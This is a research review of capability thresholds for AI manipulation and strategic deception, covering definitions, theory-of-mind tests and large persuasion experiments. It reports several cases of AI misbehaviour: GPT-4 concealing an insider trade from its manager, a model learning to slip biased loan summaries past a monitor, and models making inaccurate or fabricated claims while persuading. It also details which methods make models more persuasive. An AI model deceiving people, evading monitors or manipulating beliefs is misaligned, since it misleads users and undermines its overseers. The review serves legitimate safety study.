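# Capability thresholds for manipulation and strategic deception by general-purpose AI

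## What counts as manipulation, strategic deception and a capability threshold

General-purpose AI systems handle many kinds of task on request, from writing code to giving advice about health or money. Most are built around a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their advice can influence what people believe and do. Most of this influence is ordinary, and much of it is welcome. The concern is a system that can manipulate or deceive people well enough to cause severe harm, either because a fraudster or propagandist uses it for that purpose or because it misleads the people who oversee it.

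Since September 2023, AI companies have published safety policies for dangers of this size. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve such policies. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody acted to prevent it. Most of the twelve cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, while two list manipulation or persuasion as a threat. Manipulation is difficult to cover partly because it is harder to define than a bioweapon.

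### One recommendation, told four ways

Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's capacity to reason. Strategic deception is causing a false belief in someone because the belief serves a goal. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion and deception as a special case of manipulation. It excludes coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging, which changes how the options are presented.

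*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why the distinctions are needed. A chatbot falsely tells a user that there is strong clinical evidence that a food supplement treats anxiety. The model could give this same answer for three different reasons. It may have had no accurate information and produced a plausible sentence. It may have had access to mixed or negative evidence but agreed with a user who already believed in the supplement, because the people who rated its answers during training had rewarded agreement. Researchers call this sycophancy. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that is easier to achieve if the user believes in the supplement.

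Another chatbot gives honest advice. It summarises the trials, mentions that they disagree, and suggests that the user might try the supplement after asking a doctor. This is also an attempt to change what the user does, but it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the user examines it.

| Case | What produces the recommendation | Persuasion | Manipulation | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
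| Honest advice | Evidence that the user can weigh | Yes | No | No |
| Error | A gap in what the model learned | Yes | No | No |
| Flattery | A trained habit of agreeing | Yes | If the agreement does the persuading | No |
| Strategic lie | An objective that the false belief serves | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Flattery is hard to classify. Akbulut and colleagues reserve the word "manipulation" for deliberate subversion of someone's reasoning, and a trained habit of agreeing is hardly deliberate. But a user who buys a supplement because they enjoyed being agreed with has not weighed any evidence. A definition based on how the influence works covers this case without requiring anyone to decide what a language model does deliberately.

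The relationship between manipulation and deception is open to dispute. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, points out that much manipulation deceives nobody. People openly play on each other's emotions, and some advertising manipulates without misleading. Philosophers who accept this can still treat deception as one kind of manipulation, or they can treat the two as separate. Cohen also argues that some manipulation causes false beliefs without being deception, which undermines the view that deception is distinguished by intentionally causing a false belief. The dispute matters little for the study of severe harm, which should cover a chatbot that frightens a user into buying pills using only true statements, however philosophers classify it.

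Deception also does not require a false statement. Shi and colleagues distinguish fabrication from omission, which leaves out relevant truths, and from what they call pragmatic distortion, where every statement is true but the framing misleads. For example, a chatbot can mislead by describing the one favourable trial in detail without saying anything false. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) summarises a long disagreement among philosophers, some of whom count it as deception to let a person go on believing something false, while others insist on an intentional act. Current tests focus heavily on fabrication. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for it, while nine test omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion.

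Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the subversion of a person's reasoning, and manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. A user who sees through a manipulative sales pitch and closes the window has suffered only process harm. The European Union's AI Act focuses on outcomes, prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A developer testing a model before release, however, can observe what the model does but not yet how it affects the public.

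### Three conditions for strategic deception

Since identical sentences can have different origins, something other than the sentence has to separate the strategic lie from the error. Shi and colleagues ask for functional evidence of three conditions:

1. **An objective.** The system pursues some outcome, such as a longer conversation.
2. **A representation that misleading someone serves the objective.** Some internal state of the model encodes that the user will stay longer if she wrongly believes in the supplement.
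3. **Selection on that basis.** The model produces the claim because of that representation, and would have answered differently had the falsehood been useless.

A functional description of a state covers its causes and effects. A thermostat has a state that tracks the temperature and a setting that determines how it responds, and an engineer can describe both without deciding whether the thermostat wants the room to be warm. The three conditions describe a language model in the same way.

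This avoids a difficulty with the traditional definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes two ways around the problem. One is to weaken the definition until it no longer mentions the deceiver's mind. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) does this by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, a definition many later researchers adopted. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) weakens it further, calling a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly with all the relevant information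 and enough time to think. The other way is to look for states in the model that function as beliefs and intentions, and the three conditions take this approach.

Definitions of deception that refer to internal states are much harder to apply than behavioural ones, but they can distinguish strategic concealment from chance. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a machine that flips two coins. One determines whether it trades on insider information, and the other whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals the trade. Anyone who watched only those runs would think the machine was cheating, but the concealment was due to chance, not to any benefit the machine would get from it.

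Shkolnikov's remedy is to vary the payoff from lying. A language model that has profited from an illegal trade can protect the profit by denying the trade, but a model that has made no trade gains nothing by falsely confessing to one. A model that favours the false answer equally in both situations is merely unreliable, but if it does so only when it has a profit to protect, that is some evidence that the benefit of misleading people influences its answer. The comparison should use the scores that the model assigns to possible answers before it produces one, because language models usually pick each token partly at random and can produce a lie that they gave a low score.

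The same reasoning applies to the supplement. If nothing in the chatbot's situation depended on keeping the user engaged, the error should persist, and so should the flattery as long as the user seems keen, but the strategic lie should disappear.

In practice the cases are harder to separate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape and cannot stop. An opossum plays dead by reflex when threatened. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A dog that whines to be let out and then plays in the garden falls between the opossum and the poker player. It may be exploiting its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

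Language models often behave in ways that look like planned deception but may be learned reflexes. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The model may have planned the concealment, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely that it acquired a reflex, given how narrow the training was.

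### What a philosopher might object

Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues that behavioural definitions cannot reliably distinguish deception from error. For example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she tells John that it is Tuesday. He laughs at her. She hates being belittled, so she shows him the phone, and he believes her. Mary has caused a false belief that serves her purpose, but she has made an honest mistake. Tarsney's definition, applied to people, would count her statement as deceptive.

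The three conditions avoid this objection only if they are read strictly, so that a model cannot represent itself as misleading anyone unless it represents the claim as false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) also requires a deceiver to hold an accurate picture of the facts privately while giving out a false one. Thormann adds this requirement to the definition as a separate clause, which seems wise. A chatbot is in Mary's position if it praises the supplement to keep a user talking but its internal states wrongly encode the supplement as effective.

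Another objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet. Thormann accepts that even a thermostat has states that play the roles of belief and desire, although it cannot deceive, because none of its states concern what anybody else believes. Someone who thinks that intention requires consciousness or self-chosen goals will reply that none of this amounts to deception and that researchers have merely borrowed the word. They may be right about the word, but Thormann agrees with Tarsney that a system able to talk voters into supporting an authoritarian politician is dangerous whatever its internal states. Thormann adds that these states still affect how dangerous it is, because a system that tracks its listener's beliefs can adapt its story to each listener, while a system with a fixed reflex probably cannot.

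Researchers also disagree about whether it matters where a model's objective comes from. Shkolnikov compares a model in a role-play to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the scheme came from the scriptwriter. In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. Shi and colleagues list the experiment as a documented case of strategic deception. Shkolnikov replies that the prompt supplied the role and the goal, so the experiment does not show that GPT-4 originated either. The three conditions do not specify where an objective must come from, which resolves much of this disagreement. The origin hardly matters if the danger is fraud, since the fraudster will supply the objective, but it matters a great deal if the danger is a model that turns against its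 developers unprompted.

The strongest objection concerns evidence. To separate a reflex from a plan, researchers must make claims about a model's internal beliefs and goals, which Smith and colleagues consider "in the best case difficult and in the worst case possibly underdetermined". So although the three conditions avoid the debate about intention, applying them still requires knowing what is happening inside the model. Shi and colleagues more or less accept this. They treat accidental and strategic deception as two ends of a continuum and apply the label "strategic" to the best-supported explanation of an output, never to the output alone.

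### Ability, propensity and efficacy

Ability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to bring it out through prompting, further training or extra tools, an effort researchers call elicitation. Propensity is how often a model tries to manipulate or deceive. Efficacy is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change as a result. A model can be high on one of these and low on another. For example, a chatbot that could lie skilfully about supplements might never do so, and another might flatter every user without changing anyone's mind.

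Akbulut and colleagues found in experiments with 10,101 participants that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy. Counting manipulative phrases in transcripts is therefore not a reliable substitute for recruiting people and measuring their beliefs, although it is much cheaper. Efficacy depends on both the model and the audience, so a result from one country or subject may not apply to another.

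When the danger is misuse, a threshold is naturally based on capability, because a malicious user can overcome a model's reluctance with instructions. Propensity matters more when the danger is the model's own conduct. According to METR, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to define their risk tiers by capabilities and allows them to add propensities.

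### Three meanings of "threshold"

In research on how models change as they grow, a threshold is a sudden jump in ability, where small models fail at a task and larger ones succeed. Researchers often call such an ability emergent. Hagendorff reported that newer language models do substantially better than earlier ones on tasks about false beliefs and deceiving others. Shkolnikov cautions that the emergence of an ability is no evidence that an aim to deceive has emerged with it.

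"Threshold" can also mean matching the performance of a group of people, such as novices, professionals or the best experts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes such a level for AI research, which a model reaches when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

Safety policies use "threshold" in the remaining sense, the point at which severe harm becomes feasible. Google defines its critical levels as those at which a model, without mitigation, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For manipulation, that means systematically and substantially changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The OpenAI and Amazon policies that METR excerpts also tie their thresholds to severe harm or severe risks to public safety, and California's Senate Bill 53 refers to catastrophic risk. These documents do compare models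 with humans, but mostly to identify where severe harm becomes feasible. Google, for instance, includes a level for AI research because automating that research could quickly lead to much more powerful systems.

A system can cross a capability threshold in one of the three senses without crossing it in the others. A chatbot that sells supplements as well as the best human salesman would not necessarily endanger society, which has long coped with good salesmen. A less persuasive chatbot that holds a million conversations at once might do far more damage. Either chatbot could reach its level of ability through gradual improvement, without a sudden jump.

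Developers also need an alert threshold, a lower, measurable level that warns that a model may soon reach a capability threshold, because nobody can responsibly locate the capability threshold by causing the harm. Google designs its alert thresholds to give warning before a model can reach the critical level between full assessments.

Google derives each critical level by tracing the main routes to severe harm and identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. For manipulation and deception, it is far from obvious which capabilities belong in that set. Theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, would let the chatbot notice that its user is anxious and hopeful. The ability to persuade in conversation would let it use that knowledge, or just its fluency with facts, to change the user's beliefs. To plan and sustain a deception, it would have to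 keep its story consistent when the user asks questions. Situational awareness, a model's ability to discover and use facts about its own circumstances, would help it recognise when someone is checking. Integration is the coordinated use of several such abilities, over many steps, toward one social goal. Severe harm may require integration, but it may also come from something much cruder, such as a system that tracks nobody's beliefs and supplies more information to more people, faster than any human could.

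## Inferring what another person believes and wants

Theory of mind works as a loop. In a conversation, a person infers what the other believes and wants from what the other says and does, and from what the other was able to see. They then predict how the other would react to various replies, choose one, and learn from the response. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the value of theory of mind to the prediction step, which lets people anticipate a reaction before they act.

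A user tells a chatbot that recommends a supplement for anxiety that she has slept badly for weeks and her sister swears by the supplement. She asks whether it is safe with her blood pressure tablets, but not whether it works. A system with theory of mind could infer that she already thinks it works, wants relief, and is hesitating only because of side effects. It would then reassure her about her blood pressure rather than discuss clinical trials. If she replied that her doctor had told her to be careful, it would have to revise what it had inferred about her and try a different approach. A system without theory of mind could send every user the same sales pitch, which would sometimes happen to include the same reassurance.

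### Orders of belief

The standard test of theory of mind is a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, a child has to distinguish Sally's belief from the facts. Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket is called a first-order belief.

Now suppose that Sally watched the move through a window and Anne did not notice. Sally knows where the marble is, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket, which is a second-order belief. For a third-order belief, suppose instead that Anne saw Sally watching in a mirror, but Sally does not know this. Sally then thinks that Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket.

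The same count applies to deceptions, based on the belief that the deceiver has to produce. If Anne says that she never touched the marble, she only needs Sally to think it is in the basket, which is a first-order belief. A bluff misrepresents the bluffer's own mind. For example, Anne might lose the marble herself and still offer to sell Sally its location for a sweet. The bluff works if Sally thinks that Anne thinks she knows where the marble is, which is a second-order belief. A double bluff is a true statement that the speaker expects the listener to reject. Suppose Sally has caught Anne lying before, and Anne now says truthfully that the marble is in the box. Sally searches the basket because she thinks that Anne wants her to think the marble is in the box, which is a third-order belief.

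These are minimums. A liar with a suspicious listener also has to consider what the listener thinks of the liar's honesty. Even so, much serious fraud probably needs little nesting. The buyer of a fake investment has to believe something false about the investment, and the victim of a romance scam has to believe that the scammer loves her. A system could create both beliefs even if it couldn't carry out a double bluff.

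### How language models score

Early results were better than many researchers expected. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which Kosinski had an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved about as many as six-year-old children do. But Ullman had shown in 2023 that such success could be fragile. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an older model, passed the original versions of such stories but failed many of the altered ones.

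One likely reason is that the classic stories are widely available online with their answers, so they are probably in the training data, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. Models that reason at length before answering do better on altered stories, according to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026).

Early studies disagreed about how well models handle higher-order theory of mind. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that models did worse as the order rose. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on sixth-order inferences.

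Both tests are easier than their labels suggest. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four friends who all watch someone move a cake, each aware that the others are watching. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four layers, but anyone who knows where the cake went can answer it. The paper therefore defines a question's effective order as the number of different events needed to settle its successive layers. The cake question has an effective order of one. The story of Sally at the window has three layers but an effective order of two, because the same event settles both what Sally thinks and what she thinks Anne thinks.

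Three of the 120 fourth-order questions in HI-TOM had an effective order of four. For 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to an easier question or the object's real location. The test by Street and colleagues counts the respondent as one of the layers. Its sixth-level questions had an average effective order of two, so GPT-4's score on them is weak evidence of sixth-order reasoning.

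The newest results come from HOPTOM, a test that the same paper introduces, in which every layer depends on a separate event. In September 2026 the researchers gave it to four leading models and had them answer without extended reasoning:

| Respondent | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 62% | 59% | 33% | 36% |
| Average of four models | 74% | 45% | 44% | 20% | 22% |
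| Twenty people | 58% | 32% | 58% | 7% | 12% |

The human figures are a poor baseline because the participants read only three stories and could not look back at them while answering, whereas the models had access to the text. Adults who get only 58% of first-order questions right are probably struggling to remember the story.

The models' scores also depend heavily on how researchers test them. With extended reasoning, the average at fourth order rose from 20% to about 60%. When the models could choose from seven possible answers, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 35% to 89% across all orders, while GPT-6 Sol did not improve. In another set-up, the model only recorded who had seen what, and an ordinary computer program worked out the nested beliefs, which brought the average to 77% without extended reasoning. Anyone who wanted a model to track nested beliefs could attach a similar program, so the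 scores for unaided answers are a poor guide to the most a model could do.

### Predicting a belief and using it

All these tests make the model a spectator. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) object that a spectator can answer correctly about Sally by using the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them, without understanding how beliefs and desires produce behaviour. People mostly use theory of mind while dealing with someone, often to change what that person does. The paper calls this ability planning theory of mind. A manipulator needs it more than the ability to answer test questions about what someone believes.

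*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the same material to test whether models can predict what characters believe and whether they can act to change it. In the action task, a model has to give characters certain beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. To make Olivia wrongly believe that a laptop is in the break room, the model can bring her and the laptop there, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. To test prediction, each goal also has a matching story with questions about who believes what.

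When the goal involved a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly 84% of the time but brought about the beliefs only 34% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 81% and 48%. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, with 77% and 80%. The human participants, who had passed two practice tasks and moved the characters by dragging them on a screen, succeeded at 55% of the goals.

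So for most of these models, a good score on the questions greatly overstated their ability to use the knowledge. GPT-5, by contrast, got the questions wrong for 102 of the 440 goals, yet achieved 74 of those 102 by acting. An evaluator who had used the questions to identify goals GPT-5 couldn't achieve would have been wrong about most of them. The task is still far simpler than deceiving a person, since the characters go wherever the model sends them without questioning why.

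*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) describes a game in which two copies of a model have to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy has a profession. If one is a chef and the other a sailor, the list might be "recipe", "anchor", "salt" and "house". When both know both professions, they should choose "salt", which suits both. When only the chef knows the other's profession, and both are aware of this, the chef should realise that the sailor cannot look for a word that suits both, and choose "anchor". When neither knows the other's profession, only the neutral "house" makes sense.

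Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always made the sensible choice in the first two situations. Most of the other thirteen models, nearly all of them small, did so in only 20 to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. Models often mistakenly assumed that their partner shared their private knowledge. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew.

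### MindGames

Unlike these two tasks, MindGames, an experiment in a 2025 paper by Moore and colleagues, requires a model to find out what someone wants by talking to them. A persuader and a listener discuss three proposals, for instance on how to regulate language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and has to get the listener to choose proposal A. The listener doesn't know four of the facts, has its own likes and dislikes, and initially favours proposal C.

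The listener is a program that always picks the proposal that best fits its preferences, given the facts it has. It answers truthfully when the persuader asks what it knows or likes, but volunteers nothing, and eloquence has no effect on it. If the listener dislikes fast development, the persuader can win it over to proposal A by revealing that A slows development and C speeds it up. But if the persuader adds that B also slows development and raises public trust, which the listener likes, the listener will choose B. The persuader therefore loses if it reveals everything, and also if it reveals nothing.

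Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are fatal and five make no difference. A persuader who revealed n facts at random, with possible repeats, would win with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both fatal facts, and the bracket is the probability of then including both necessary ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, when n is six. Moore and colleagues set the chance level a little higher, at 10%.

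The persuader can see what the listener knows and likes in the "revealed" version of the game, but has to ask in the "hidden" version. The 124 human participants played about 200 games of each version and won 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, won 78% of the revealed games, but its win rate in the hidden games was 11 percentage points lower than people's and not reliably better than chance.

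The model lost mainly because it did not ask what the listener knew and wanted. Its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything the listener knew and wanted in about 40% of games, and no model did so in more than 23%. People also improved as the conversation went on, from no wins after one message to 29% after eight, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

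For a capability threshold, it matters whether o1-preview was unable to do this or just didn't do it by default. A hint that questions might help did not raise the success rate. But when the researchers showed o1-preview a complete winning game, it won 60% of the time, and when they made it choose at every turn between asking and revealing, it won 80%. They ran only 20 games of each variation, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that o1-preview could use what a listener told it and mostly failed to ask, which a fraudster could fix with a better prompt.

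### From the bot to real people

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with o3, a stronger reasoning model from April 2025. Against the bot, o3 failed in the same way. It asked fewer questions than people (4.7 per game versus 6.1) and revealed twice as many facts. In one transcript, it told the bot that a drop in safety was a "10-point swing", although effects in the game have a direction but no size.

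The researchers then replaced the bot with human listeners. They gave some listeners a role with assigned preferences and offered them a bonus for choosing well according to those preferences. Other listeners relied on their own opinions, which they had given in a survey beforehand.

| Listener | Persuader | Wins, hidden | Wins, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
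| Role-players | People | 34% | 35% |
| Role-players | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own opinions | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own opinions | o3 | 43% | 94% |

With human listeners, o3's handicap disappeared. Its leads in the hidden games could be due to chance, but it clearly beat human persuaders in the revealed ones. The samples are small, and the 94% comes from just 18 games because the researchers discarded another 65 in which the listener's first choice did not match the preferences inferred from the survey.

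Yet o3 had not learned to investigate its listeners. In the hidden games with role-players, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game and still won half the games. The researchers calculated that the bot, given the facts disclosed in those conversations, would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of them.

Several things made the role-players easier to persuade than the bot. They volunteered what they cared about, so o3 did not need to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot stuck with its original favourite, while the role-players may have been happy to choose the one the persuader wanted. Some persuaders also seem to have changed what the role-players valued. In one conversation, for example, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. The role-players almost never chose worse than the bot would have, so the experiment is better evidence about persuasion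 than about manipulation.

Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning theory of mind. The part about human listeners looks solid. The claim that o3 lacks the ability is weaker, as they partly concede, because a model might fail against the bot for other reasons, such as poor planning over many steps or an expectation that the other side will cooperate, as people normally do. Newer models may also do better. GPT-5's success at planting false beliefs is some evidence of this, although that task didn't require the model to find anything out by asking.

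Nobody seems to have published a study that scores many persuaders on theory of mind and measures how much each one changes real people's minds. Such a study would show how much theory of mind contributes to influence. Moore and colleagues propose comparing each person's results with the bot to their results with human listeners, but leave this to future work. Their averages suggest that the link is weak, since o3 did far worse than people with the bot in the hidden games but at least as well as people with human listeners. The small effect of personalised messages in larger experiments is also consistent with a weak link. But a comparison of one model with one group of volunteers cannot establish a correlation.

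How much theory of mind a model needs to deceive someone may also depend on the listener. Moore and colleagues expect tailored arguments to matter more with people who think carefully about what they hear. If they are right, a model needs less theory of mind to defraud a trusting stranger than to mislead an auditor, who reveals little and is hard to persuade with rhetoric.

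## Changing minds in conversation

Researchers can measure how much a model changes people's minds by asking them what they think before and after they talk to it, whether or not the model understands them. The largest experiments of this kind come from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

### How a persuasion experiment works

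Each participant first rates their agreement with a statement, such as a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them either to a conversation with a persuader or to a control group, whose members talk about something unrelated or skip the conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again. Since only chance decides who meets the persuader, the two groups should be alike on average beforehand, and a clear difference afterwards is evidence of the persuader's effect:

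effect = average second rating after persuasion − average second rating in the control group

Researchers express this in percentage points (pp) and usually adjust it for the first ratings, which makes the estimate more precise.

In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), GPT-5.2 argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed, and their belief fell by 14.6 points on average. Belief also fell by 1.4 points in a control group that chatted with the model about something irrelevant, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Ratings can drift without any persuasion, so the effect of the arguments is the difference between the two groups, about 13 points.

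An average shift of 10 percentage points could mean that everyone moved 10 points or that one person in ten reversed their opinion completely. In the conspiracy experiment, 23% of those who had thought the theory more likely true than false came to think it more likely false.

### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They randomly varied the model, its instructions, its training and the information it had about the participant. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

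The simplest instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, produced an average shift of 8.3 percentage points. An instruction to supply facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, or 27% more, and beat the six other strategies. Two well-known techniques, moral reframing (which ties a policy to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (which starts by drawing out the listener's views), did worse than the simple instruction. Both depend on understanding the listener, so if theory of mind helped with persuasion, it should have helped with these two.

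Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, but only one of the two methods worked. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no measurable difference. The other method used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 percentage points to the effect of freely downloadable models. It raised the effect of one with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 to 9 points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice among them to matter.

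Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average and never more than 1 point. In the first experiment, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In later ones, they also used nine facts about the person, such as age, education and party. A model without this information could still respond to what the participant typed, so the experiments measured only the added benefit of having information about the participant before the conversation.

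The number of factual claims predicted persuasion much better. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in 91,000 conversations. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 percentage point increase in persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models that AI companies had trained for release. These are correlations. An instruction to use facts may also make a model write more or sound more certain, and either could explain the effect.

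The extra claims were also less reliable. A model with web search rated 81% of all claims accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims accurate under the instruction to use facts and 78% under the other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction shifted opinion by 15.9 percentage points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

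The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may make false claims because, as they need more and more facts, they eventually run out of reliable ones.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

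### Against paid experts

A model may out-argue bored volunteers and still lose to skilled persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited the best human persuaders they could find and paid them to win. The researchers compared them with six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on ten British policy issues. Listeners were not told whether their partner was a person, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

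| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour, with £10 for the top tenth | 4.7pp | 8.2pp |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 13 tournament conversations as practice; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2pp | 5.6pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice; £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9pp | 5.9pp |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues; 8 hours of paid research; prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3pp | 4.6pp |
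| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool; same prizes | 9.7pp | 4.1pp |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants and four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job. Debaters and tournament winners earned a bonus for each conversation, and the bonus was larger when their effect was larger relative to the AI's.

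No individual human persuader did better than the AI. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two studies, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 percentage points, 4 points below the AI's. Of the listeners who began by opposing the policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

The unusually thorough coaching let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's view, and what the AI would have said in their place at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could be chance.

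In a further experiment, the listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Their conversations increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, told to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

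These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9pp to 1.9pp, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

The conditions of the contest also favored the AI. Canvassers could not be seen or heard, and all the persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. The result is weak evidence of how an AI would compare with a good canvasser on a doorstep, or with someone's own doctor.

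### The same AI at human speed

In the first study, debaters wrote 54-word replies and took about 95 seconds on each. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues call this rate of writing "throughput". In the second study, they removed the AI's advantage by delaying each of its replies by about 92 seconds and aiming for an average length of 51 words.

The delay was easy to impose, but models do not reliably keep to a word limit. The researchers therefore set each model a new target every day:

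target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 61 words by the halfway point, its target for the rest would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words. The models ended up averaging 55 words.

At this speed and length, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1pp to 0.0pp (margin of error about ±1.7pp). Factual claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Listeners' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by just over half as much.

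This is better evidence than the earlier correlation because the researchers changed the throughput themselves. It also fits the rest of their data, where the average number of claims predicted the effect of both human and AI persuaders. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, they found no reliable difference between the AI and people.

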